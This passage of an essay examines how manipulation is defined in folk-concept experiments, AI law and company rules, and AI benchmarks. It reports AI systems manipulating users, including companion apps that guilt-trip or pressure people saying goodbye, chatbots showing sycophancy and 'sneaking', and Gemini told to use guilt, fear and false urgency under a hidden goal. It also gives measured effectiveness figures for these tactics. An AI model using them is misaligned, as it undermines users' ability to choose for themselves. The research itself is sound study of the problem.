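| Pretends to be ill to avoid a test, and turns out to be ill | No | Yes | Yes | 3.27 |
| Says truthfully that her ex has been ill, to hide that she saw him | No | No | Yes | 3.22 |
| Calls in sick on the day of a match, and really is ill | No | Yes | No | 1.63 |
| Truthfully says who moved a chess piece | No | No | No | 1.24 |

The mean scores again differ in the predicted direction in all 19 pairs, though in one by only 0.05. But the weights are very different. Averaged across the stories, falsity adds about 3.1 points, the intention to deceive 1.4 and the speaker's belief only 0.7. The nurse who mixes up the operations scores 4.59 here, compared with 1.94 to 2.97 among American, Arab and Hungarian readers. People can therefore respond to the same features and still disagree about whether someone lied.

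The result for belief is less secure than the others because it depends partly on the story about the match. Adha's readers tended to see the character in that story simply as a sick man telling the truth. Since each combination of features had only one story, the effect of an odd plot can be mistaken for the effect of a feature.

Graded scores also don't rule out a definition. Adha cites Turri and Turri, who concluded in 2015 that a lie must be false and that someone whose dishonest statement turns out to be true only thinks she is lying. A reader who can answer only "lied" or "did not lie" may choose "lied" just to avoid excusing her.

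### What the ratings should look like

Suppose researchers wrote stories that differed only in whether they contained trickery or pressure, and asked readers to rate each one from 1 (clearly not manipulation) to 7 (clearly manipulation). In an idealised case, the average ratings would be as follows.

| The story contains | Only trickery counts | Either is enough | Each adds something | Half the readers require trickery, half require pressure |
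|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trickery | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Pressure | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first column of ratings fits a single-feature theory, the second fits a disjunctive definition, and the third fits a cluster account. The fourth has the same averages as the third, although nobody in that group has a cluster concept. Researchers would have to look at individual answers to tell these two groups apart. Readers with a cluster concept would each rate a story that involves only pressure at about 4, while readers in the fourth group would each rate it either 1 or 7.

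Asking people twice whether the same cases are manipulation would also help. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two separate sessions. They were consistent about clear cases, but on unclear ones, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers. If D'Ambrosio is right that people use several precise concepts of manipulation, they should disagree with each other but mostly stick to their own answers, unless they switch between concepts. If they all share one concept with blurred edges, they should often change their answers.

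The second pattern wouldn't refute every unified theory. Noggle thinks that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes, so he could expect either to be enough for manipulation. To test his view, researchers would have to vary whether the target makes a mistake.

### How tactics group together

In *Tactics of Manipulation* (1987), the psychologist David Buss, with Gomes and other colleagues, asked 67 students what they did to get a romantic partner to do something or stop doing it. They made a list of 35 acts from the answers, then asked 59 dating couples how likely they and their partners were to do each one.

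Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items that vary together, produced six groups: charm, silent treatment, coercion, reason, "regression" (such as sulking and pouting) and debasement. In the follow-up, *Manipulation in close relationships* (1992), Buss found the same six groups and six others, including paying money, returning favours and "hardball", which combined threats, lies and violence.

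These groups show which acts the same people tend to perform, so they do not show that manipulation is many things. The mostly positive correlations between tactics suggest that people who often use one tactic to influence a partner often use others. They are not evidence that the tactics share a common core. People who buy flour also tend to buy eggs, but that does not make flour and eggs the same kind of food. When Buss and colleagues adjusted the ratings for how much each person used tactics overall, clear groups no longer appeared consistently.

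The studies also use "manipulation" much more broadly than philosophers do. Buss and colleagues apply it to intentional ways of changing one's surroundings, with no suggestion of bad intent. The most common tactic they found was giving reasons, and another was coercion. Philosophers usually contrast both with manipulation. The students who supplied the acts were asked what they did to influence a partner, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would call manipulation.

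### Manipulation that people notice

Research on websites bears more directly on whether manipulation must be hidden. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people about "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they would not make if fully informed and able to choose freely. The sample matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnic origin. Participants saw ten web pages, nine with dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each and tried to describe anything that might influence them. They then read an explanation of each design and rated how likely it was to influence them.

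People were generally aware that such designs affect them, but this did not enable them to resist. A companion paper, *All in one stroke?* (2021), reports that participants' general awareness did not correlate with how likely they thought they were to be influenced, though those who spotted more of the designs expected to be influenced less.

In his post for Cardiff University, Klenk cites the survey as evidence that manipulation need not be covert. He has in mind the theory of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define manipulation as influencing people in a way they are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. They could reply that a shopper may see a countdown timer without realising how much it hurries her, and that looking for tricks in a survey is different from noticing one while booking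 a flight.

The survey is weaker evidence about the word. Participants weren't deciding for themselves which designs to call manipulative, because Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues chose the designs and used "manipulative" in some of their questions, as a word people would understand. When people raise the complaint themselves, they may not be able to explain it. *From Awareness to Action* (2023) describes earlier research in which users sensed that something was "off" but couldn't say precisely what made them feel manipulated. This fits Cohen's view that people recognise manipulation by perception, but they could also be responding to a single feature they can't name.

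### Experiments that vary the story

In a few experiments, researchers have changed one detail of a case at a time and asked people how manipulative it seemed. Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, gave each American participant one of several short stories. In one set, a man sways the reader's vote against a mayor, with or without offering reasons. He is either a close friend who shares the reader's outlook or an acquaintance whose outlook is unknown. The analysis covered 403 people for this set and 428 for another set about an app that promotes healthy eating.

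In the voting stories, both giving reasons and sharing an outlook made the influence seem less manipulative. Their effects were similar in size, and neither clearly depended on the other. This resembles the pattern we would expect if manipulation were a cluster concept, although averages cannot distinguish that from a population in which different people use different criteria. The results also suggest that people care about who is influencing them as well as how, while a list of mechanisms covers only how. But ratings for "manipulative" and "objectionable" correlated at 0.62, so some readers may have used "manipulative" simply to express disapproval.

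*The honesty behind tears* reports an experiment comparing ratings of people shown with and without tears, in contexts that the researchers had designed to seem either manipulative or ordinary. Tears raised the average rating for "manipulative" more in the manipulative contexts (from 3.99 to 4.44) than in the ordinary ones (from 3.40 to 3.58). This gives modest support to Cohen's claim that a feature can count for more in some situations than in others.

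People may also apply the word loosely. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that various statements and headlines were manipulative. Items that discredited people on irrelevant grounds, such as one dismissing an economist's views on inflation because of a fine for reckless driving, averaged 4.69. Neutral items, such as "Economists explain how recessions occur", averaged 3.59. Participants may have been using the word vaguely, or they may have distrusted headlines in general.

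### Symptoms and criteria

A feature can raise ratings of how manipulative an act is without being part of the concept of manipulation. Secretive people often have selfish motives, so readers may call a secretive act manipulative because they take secrecy as a sign of those motives. Sweetser (2012) argues in *The definition of lie* that the structure of the word "lie" depends on people's shared models of how they exchange information. Varied judgments about manipulation could similarly have a simpler common source. Researchers could test the secrecy example by stating the influencer's motives in the story. If secrecy then stopped affecting the ratings, it probably mattered only as a sign of motive.

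The choice of cases also affects the result. A study with twenty kinds of deception and one guilt trip would make deception look central to manipulation. Agreement among people or programs that label texts as manipulative would not solve this problem, because they could all be following the same instructions.

Usage can also be confused. English speakers used to call whales fish, and a survey at the time would have recorded this without showing that whales were fish. Manipulation has no underlying biology against which we could check our usage, so usage matters more here. But a philosopher who found that people call any influence they dislike "manipulative" could reasonably set some of those uses aside.

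### An experiment on "manipulation"

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on "manipulation" like Coleman and Kay's on "lie". Such an experiment could vary whether an influence is hidden, whether it is intentional, whether it harms the target and whether it involves pressure. These four features give 16 combinations, and 65 pairs in which one version has all the features of another and at least one more. Some versions would be hard to write. A story about hidden, unintentional pressure, for example, might describe guests who stay late because their host looks hurt, though she doesn't know she looks that way and they don't realise they are responding to it.

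Each combination should appear in several stories, so that one odd story can't distort the result. Readers should be able to answer "misled", "pressured" or "persuaded" as well as "manipulated", and should say separately whether the act was wrong. Some readers should answer again a few weeks later.

Testing the unified theories would take further pairs of stories. One pair could use Irving's two sulks, with the same words and intention in each. On Noggle's theory, only the milder sulk is manipulative, because only it relies on a mistake by Tonya. If readers called both equally manipulative, her mistake would not explain their judgments. A pair to test Klenk's theory could have two doctors exaggerate the dangers of smoking in the same words, one to help the patient appreciate a real risk and the other only to meet a target for patients who quit. If readers judged both doctors alike, Klenk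 would have to explain why the second doctor's indifference did not affect their judgments.

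## Lists of manipulative techniques in AI law and company rules

People who write rules about manipulation have to do so before surveys show what the word covers. The EU's AI Act lists techniques and adds conditions, such as harm. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on broad principles, which they illustrate with examples. The logical form of these rules affects which systems they cover and what a company has to change to comply.

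### The wording of Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU bans outright. Point (a) of its first paragraph deals with harmful manipulation. A company breaks it only if all of the following are true:

1. The company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, purposefully manipulative techniques or deceptive techniques.
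3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, calls these conditions cumulative, meaning that all of them must be met. The alternatives are all within individual conditions. Multiplying the main alternatives gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 ways to break the rule, all of which involve a distorted decision and actual or likely significant harm.

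The list of techniques can't define manipulation, because "manipulative" is one of the items on it, though it looks like a disjunctive account. The distortion requirement is closer to a unified account. Whichever technique a company uses, the rule applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to decide, which is roughly what Noggle means by degrading someone's decision-making. Most theories of manipulation don't include a harm requirement. Here it selects the manipulation that the law should stop, much as Sunstein's proposed right covers only some forms.

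Whether the EU's AI Act bans a manipulative technique depends heavily on harm. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may find this stressful, but the Commission does not consider significant harm likely, so the ban doesn't apply even if the chatbot manipulates them. By contrast, the guidelines treat a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone as a clear example of a deceptive technique.

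The list has grown in the same way as the philosophers' lists. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament led to manipulative and deceptive ones being added. The Forum reports that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must.

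Exploiting a vulnerability has its own ban in point (b) and is not among the techniques listed in point (a). The ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like point (a), it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. A company could therefore break it with a system that hides nothing. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI toy offers children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and the children may know exactly what it is encouraging them to do.

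This is much narrower than Rudinow's account, in which a manipulator can play on any supposed weakness. Under the guidelines, debt or migration status can count as a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may fall under point (a).

In 2026, the EU amended Article 5 without changing either ban. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amending regulation expanded the list of prohibited practices from eight to ten and removed nothing already in force. The additions concern AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

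### Rules about what a model could do to many people

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of AI models meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The risk is that a model could enable someone to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of a large population, or of decision-makers with a lot at stake, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

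The inclusion of persuasion is surprising, but the word "distort" presumably excludes honest arguments. The Code also singles out long conversations, and influence that people can't reasonably detect, as particularly worrying. It requires strategic distortion in every case but neither of these features, so they work like criteria in a cluster account.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds at which the company's models would need extra safeguards, and the September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if its manipulative capabilities could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The threshold doesn't list techniques. Like Barnhill's and Sunstein's practical approach, it identifies the influence that matters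 by its consequences. But it still uses the word "manipulative", so someone has to decide whether a model that changes millions of minds with sound arguments has a manipulative capability or a persuasive one.

A 2012 Facebook experiment helps show how these thresholds differ from Article 5. Sunstein recounts that Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether it could affect their emotions. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to write fewer positive posts. Suppose a company used AI to do something similar before an election, making millions of people slightly more fearful. It might be impossible to show that any of them suffered significant harm or made a different decision, which would make Article 5 hard to apply. The Code's concern with large populations fits this case much better. But a chatbot that tricks one pensioner out of his savings could break Article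 5 while falling far below Google DeepMind's threshold.

### Principles illustrated by examples

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, as the company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The value most relevant to manipulation is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

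A rule about protecting people's agency covers more than manipulation. A model that gives advice and discourages questions about it may also leave people less able to choose for themselves, even if the advice is good and nobody would call the model manipulative. Whoever writes such a rule therefore doesn't have to decide which of these failures count as manipulation.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that applies the value to a user about to send an angry email. The model may point out that he could regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made. On this view, a model may influence people by helping them reflect, but it may not choose for them based on what it thinks they want.

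In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) also promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left such "red-line" commitments unchanged.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company combines general principles with explicit rules and worked examples. Most examples pair an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one, often for a difficult request near an important boundary. OpenAI compares this to a written constitution that needs case law. A reader can learn from such pairs where a boundary lies even if nobody can state a rule for it, much as Wittgenstein thought people learn what a game is from examples.

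This works only if the examples are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones, several considerations support the same answer, so the model doesn't learn what to do when those considerations conflict. An example in which a chatbot lies, threatens and preys on a child would not help decide whether a chatbot that only sulks is manipulative.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to a definition. It describes manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. This is a familiar kind of unified account, based on bypassing reason, but what it covers depends heavily on what "illegitimate" means. The constitution partly explains the term by listing legitimate means, which include evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that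 are accurate and relevant.

The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. This makes secrecy a symptom of manipulation and not a necessary condition, so a guilt trip can still count as manipulation when the target sees what is happening. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Spec's principles of action. This emphasis on character has something in common with Baron's account of manipulativeness as a vice.

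### Can a list demand conflicting remedies?

In his post for Cardiff University, Klenk objects on practical grounds to accounts that list features of manipulation, such as those he finds in work by Marietjie Botes and Marcello Ienca. Suppose the list includes both hidden influence and harm. A designer who makes the influence transparent deals with the first item, but this may conflict with preventing harm. Klenk thinks a long list makes it too difficult to work out consistent requirements for designers. He advises against such accounts unless we become convinced that no simpler, unified criterion exists.

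A rule against A or B or C requires people to avoid all three. That may be demanding, but it is consistent, which removes part of this worry. A company that discloses a harmful influence, for example, has still not complied, because the harm remains.

A list of manipulative features creates a real conflict only if avoiding one feature introduces another. Suppose a crisis chatbot keeps a suicidal woman talking by asking about her dog until a human counsellor is free. If it explains why it is asking, she may leave and come to harm. If the list counts either hiddenness or harm as a violation, the chatbot seems to have no acceptable option.

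Article 5 avoids this problem because it joins harm to the other conditions with "and". The chatbot is hiding something, but it is not likely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply, even without disclosure. Klenk's dilemma is a problem for only some lists. But because the conditions joined by "and" must all be met, a company accused of manipulation can defend itself by disputing whichever one is hardest to prove.

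### A companion that won't let go

Suppose a man of forty who lives alone tells his AI companion most nights that he wants to go to bed. It replies that he is all it has, that it will be lonely without him, and that it is telling him this because it wants him to stay. He understands what it is doing, feels guilty and usually stays another hour. The company designed the companion to do this because longer conversations sell subscriptions.

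A notice explaining that the companion may encourage people to keep chatting would do little for him, since he already knows. In the survey by Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues, general awareness of manipulative designs did not enable people to resist them. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* notes that disclosure can't make a practice lawful if it meets all the conditions of Article 5. Disclosure helps only when it causes one of those conditions not to be met, for instance by correcting a false belief.

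| Rule | Does it cover this companion? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Possibly | Whether guilt impairs an informed decision, and how much harm results |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Probably not | The user's age, disability or social and economic situation |
| Code of Practice | Not from this case alone | Whether the model could distort behaviour on a large scale |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Not from this case alone | Whether severe harm on a large scale is likely |
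| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, by default | How far a developer can change the default |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | Whether the guilt trip works against the user's interests |

Point (a) is the hardest to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as aimed at manipulation that people do not notice, which would exclude the companion. But recital 29, part of the preamble courts use to interpret the Act, also mentions techniques that people notice and still can't control or resist. The phrase "informed decision" is a more serious difficulty. The man has all the information he needs, so for point (a) to apply, a court would have to accept that guilt can impair an informed decision without making anyone less informed.

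It might be easier to charge the company with deception, because the companion claims to be lonely and may not be. But the company could rewrite the script so that the companion truthfully told the user that his streak of 200 nightly chats would end, and that it would be a shame to throw away everything they had built. The companion would still be pressuring him with guilt, and a rule that covered only deception would not prevent that.

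According to the Commission's guidelines, companion apps can make people emotionally dependent, with serious consequences. An extra hour with an app on one evening is not a significant harm, but months of poor sleep and lost contact with friends might be. The rule is therefore least useful on the first night, when it would be easiest to leave the app.

If the user were thirteen, point (b) could apply because of his age, and nobody would need to show that he was badly informed. The man's loneliness does not give him the same protection, even if it makes the guilt trip just as effective.

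The company rules cover the first night as well. Keeping someone from going to bed by making him feel guilty plainly doesn't strengthen his ability to choose. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A developer might instruct the model to play a clingy character, and OpenAI would then have to rely on its commitment against manipulation or on another firm limit. Anthropic's constitution is more direct. It bars businesses that build on Claude from using it to manipulate users against their interests, and its examples include false urgency, exploiting emotions and threats.

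These rules apply only to the companies' own models, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A companion built on another developer's model might have no such rules.

### Separate techniques, separate thresholds

Klenk is right that no single remedy would deal with everything the companion does. Stopping the companion from claiming to be lonely would deal with the deception, and having it say goodnight as soon as the user does would deal with the pressure. Age checks would protect children, and a limit on late-night sessions might reduce dependence. These measures don't conflict, and a law could require each for a different reason.

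EU law already works this way in places. Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty applies without proof of significant harm, and disclosure is the right remedy because the problem is that people don't know they are dealing with an AI.

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices contains a general ban on practices that distort consumers' decisions and a list of practices that are always unfair. One item on the list forbids traders from explicitly telling consumers that their job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer doesn't buy. This is an open guilt trip, and the ban applies even if the statement is true. To apply this ban, a court doesn't have to decide whether the consumer made a mistake, or whether guilt trips share anything with false countdown timers.

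A similar rule for AI companions might forbid the system to make a user feel responsible for its feelings or survival once he has said goodbye. Engineers could test for that much more easily than for "purposefully manipulative techniques". Klenk could reply that legislators still need some criterion for deciding which practices to add. They do, but it could be as simple as whether a tactic makes it hard for people to stop using a product, and it wouldn't also have to cover subliminal messages.

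Specific rules matter most when penalties are high. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, so it should be able to tell beforehand whether its product is legal. The Commission's guidelines help, but the Bundesnetzagentur notes that they are not binding. Case decisions have not yet provided much guidance. The bans took effect in February 2025, but the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's 2026 review of the bans. A year after the bans took effect, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The Forum dates enforceability a year earlier than the Commission does.

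The disadvantage of specific rules is that they leave gaps. The Portuguese government's summary of the review, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, describes the gap that the two bans added in 2026 were meant to close. Legislators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that the new bans apply from 2 December. The wait after the agreement was almost seven months, on top of the time needed to notice the problem and negotiate, while a company could change a companion's script in an afternoon.

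A general clause can cover new tactics as soon as they appear, but it may also discourage harmless products. Suppose a user asks a language app to keep him practising until nine, and the app reminds him of this when he wants to stop. The reminder may make him feel guilty, but it appeals to his own plan, which he can change. A company that feared a large fine might still remove the reminder.

Companies that write rules for their own models can take more risks with broad principles. A model that misapplies one will usually give an overcautious answer, and the company can then revise the rule or retrain the model. OpenAI still defends detailed rules, arguing that they make behaviour more predictable and give the public something definite to criticise. For a legislature, the consumer directive's combination of a list and a general principle seems better than either alone. Specific bans could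 cover recognisable tactics, such as the companion's guilt trip, without requiring proof of significant harm, and the general ban would cover tactics that nobody had thought to list.

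## Lists of manipulative techniques in AI tests

Most researchers who test whether AI models manipulate people have chosen categories of manipulation, such as guilt trips or false urgency, and measured how often each one occurs. Their results depend on how the model behaves, which categories they choose, and how they combine those categories into a score.

### From four features to a map of mechanisms

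Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked for features that could apply to any system, whatever tactics it used. They were interested in systems that manipulate people without any designer intending it, and they described four features:

- Incentives: the system earns more reward in training if it changes what people think, feel or do.
- Intent: the system seems to be planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. This doesn't require a human-like mind.
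- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off.

A video service may train its recommender to keep people watching. The recommender then has an incentive to steer them into a long series, which they finish only because they have already spent so much time on it. If it recommends the series once by chance, it does so without intent, even though the incentive exists.

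Carroll and colleagues found problems with all four features. A system may have an incentive but never act on it, and researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. People may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is there, and it isn't clear which of these matters. Deciding whether a change in someone's political views is harmful requires a contested value judgment.

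They still thought that manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, people who know about an influence are persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This doesn't account for emotional blackmail, which people can recognise and resent without being coerced.

Later in 2023, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* used incentives, intent and covertness to interpret the phrase "purposefully manipulative" in the draft law. It accepted covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warned that relying on it can backfire.

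*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes six mechanisms by which AI systems persuade people, and 37 model features that contribute to them. It ranks the mechanisms by their risk of "process harm", which is damage to the way a person makes decisions, whatever the outcome.

| Mechanism | Some contributing features | Risk of process harm |
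|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, fake expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, threats, social pressure | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulating emotions | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to the user's mood | Lower |

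This list is not a disjunctive definition of manipulation. It includes politeness because politeness helps a model persuade, and nobody thinks politeness alone is manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs separately, as those that exploit biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. They also warn that an exhaustive list is not feasible, that the features overlap, and that the risk probably depends on how the features combine.

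Klenk's label "laundry list", from his post for Cardiff University, fits one of its two targets poorly. *Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior* (Botes, 2022) gives a unified account, on which manipulation is essentially influence that escapes detection. It also lists three things that together put people's autonomy at risk: too little information, a moment of vulnerability, and an influence that targets that vulnerability. But the risk comes from their combination, so scoring them separately would miss it.

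Requiring secrecy also affects how Botes classifies cases. Some pop-up advertisements are so persistent that people buy the product just to get rid of them. Botes calls this coercion, although it looks like ordinary nagging. The other paper Klenk mentions, *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* by Ienca (2023), is a literature review, and a reviewer can collect features from many theories without claiming that any one feature is enough for manipulation.

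### Three tests and what they counted

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts, with help from language models, to provoke six "dark patterns" in chatbots. The patterns were:

- favouring the developer's own products (brand bias);
- acting as the user's friend (user retention);
- dishonestly reinforcing the user's opinions (sycophancy);
- posing as a person (anthropomorphisation);
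- producing harmful content (harmful generation);
- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it (sneaking).

The test covered 14 models, all now well out of date. On average, 48% of replies showed the pattern the prompt was meant to provoke, from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. Because the prompts were adversarial, these figures do not measure how often the patterns occur in ordinary use.

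Harmful generation seems out of place on this list. A chatbot that gives criminal advice to a user who asked for it may be dangerous, but it isn't manipulating that user. Removing the category changes the ranking of some models. With all six categories, GPT-4o averages 55%, which is worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash's 53%. Without harmful generation, GPT-4o averages 50%, which is better than Gemini 1.5 Flash's 57%.

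De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, drew their categories from the replies they collected. They ran 200 chats on each of six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing a user who said goodbye after four exchanges. They found six tactics in the apps' answers to the goodbye: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, acting abandoned, pressing the user with questions, ignoring the goodbye, and using the language of physical restraint.

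Across five of the apps, 37.4% of 1,000 replies contained at least one tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none in 200 replies. Including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of the tactics. They could then leave or keep talking. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which the companion answered a goodbye with either one of the tactics or a plainer farewell, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

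| Companion's reply to "goodbye" | Average further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint kept people talking longest, mainly by making them curious. Anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after all five tactics, since some people wrote back to object. Guilt explained none of the effects, but people may feel little guilt about leaving a companion they met 15 minutes earlier. These results support the claim that manipulation has many mechanisms.

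The comparison has a weakness. The ordinary farewell closed the conversation, while the hint invited a reply. The experiment did not include an honest question, which might also have kept people talking.

People rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the plain farewell, but the hint did not make them significantly more likely to leave the app or criticise it to others. A company that relied on complaints would therefore probably remove the language of restraint and keep the hint, which was more than twice as effective at prolonging the chat.

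*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measured both manipulative tactics and their effects. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that argued mostly for one side.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other they told it not to deceive people or make up information. They looked for eight tactics from El-Sayed and colleagues' work:

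- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- disparaging other groups or people;
- making people doubt their surroundings;
- making people doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

They counted tactics only in the conversations about public policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when they had told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had only given it a goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, though both did better than the cards in some respects. In the investment studies, the version told to manipulate was more likely to strengthen views people already held, while in the supplement studies it was more likely to reverse them.

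Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging others and sowing doubt about people's surroundings correlated with more change in belief. These correlations don't establish what the tactics caused. A model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Still, researchers can't assume that a model that uses more of the listed tactics has more influence.

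A change of belief is also not enough to show manipulation, because good arguments change beliefs too. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure of effects "persuasive" efficacy. They assigned the direction of persuasion at random, so the model's goal did not depend on which investment was better for the person. On Klenk's theory, that matters more than the eight tactics, because manipulation depends on whether the model chose its arguments to show people their reasons or just to reach the goal.

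*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that discloses a chatbot's manipulation to users, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. Gemini had a hidden goal in both of Google DeepMind's conditions. Under this definition, it could count as manipulative throughout a conversation in which it used none of the eight tactics, and the figure of 8.8% would then be far too low.

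### Two models, four scores

Even when researchers agree on a list, they can disagree about which model is worse. Suppose they test two models for five tactics. Model A uses guilt trips in 30% of chats and never uses the other four. Model B uses each of the five in 6% of chats, independently of the others.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate across the five tactics | 6% | 6% |
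| Chats with at least one tactic | 30% | 27% |
| Chats with at least two tactics | 0% | 3% |
| Rate for the most common tactic | 30% | 6% |

A's average is 30% divided by five, or 6%. If B's use of each tactic is independent of the others, the chance that it uses none of them in a chat is 0.94⁵, or about 73%, so it uses at least one in about 27% of chats. That figure would be 30% if B never used two tactics in the same chat, and 6% if it always used all five together, though those chats would be very manipulative.

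On a disjunctive definition, any one of the listed tactics is enough to make a chat manipulative, so the natural score is the share of chats with at least one. A supporter of a unified account could use the same score, but only as a proxy for the underlying feature. Noggle, for example, would want to know how often the model leads people into mistakes. A chat with three tactics might give him more evidence of a mistake than a chat with one, but it wouldn't necessarily contain more manipulation.

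On a cluster account, it matters which features occur together. A researcher could give each chat a weighted total of its features, then count the chats with high totals. The table shows a crude version, which counts every chat with at least two tactics, and B is the worse model by that count. The average can't show this, because it is 6% whether B's tactics are spread across many chats or concentrated in a few.

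A pluralist has the least reason to combine the rates. Jongepier and Klenk suggest, for example, that sulking to get one's way might always be bad, while comforting a friend by manipulative means might be fine. A tester who took this view would set a separate limit for each tactic. If each limit were 10%, A would fail because of its guilt trips and B would pass.

Another drawback is that the average depends on how many tactics the researchers list. If they added five more that A never uses, A's average would fall from 6% to 3%, even though A would still make people feel guilty in 30% of chats.

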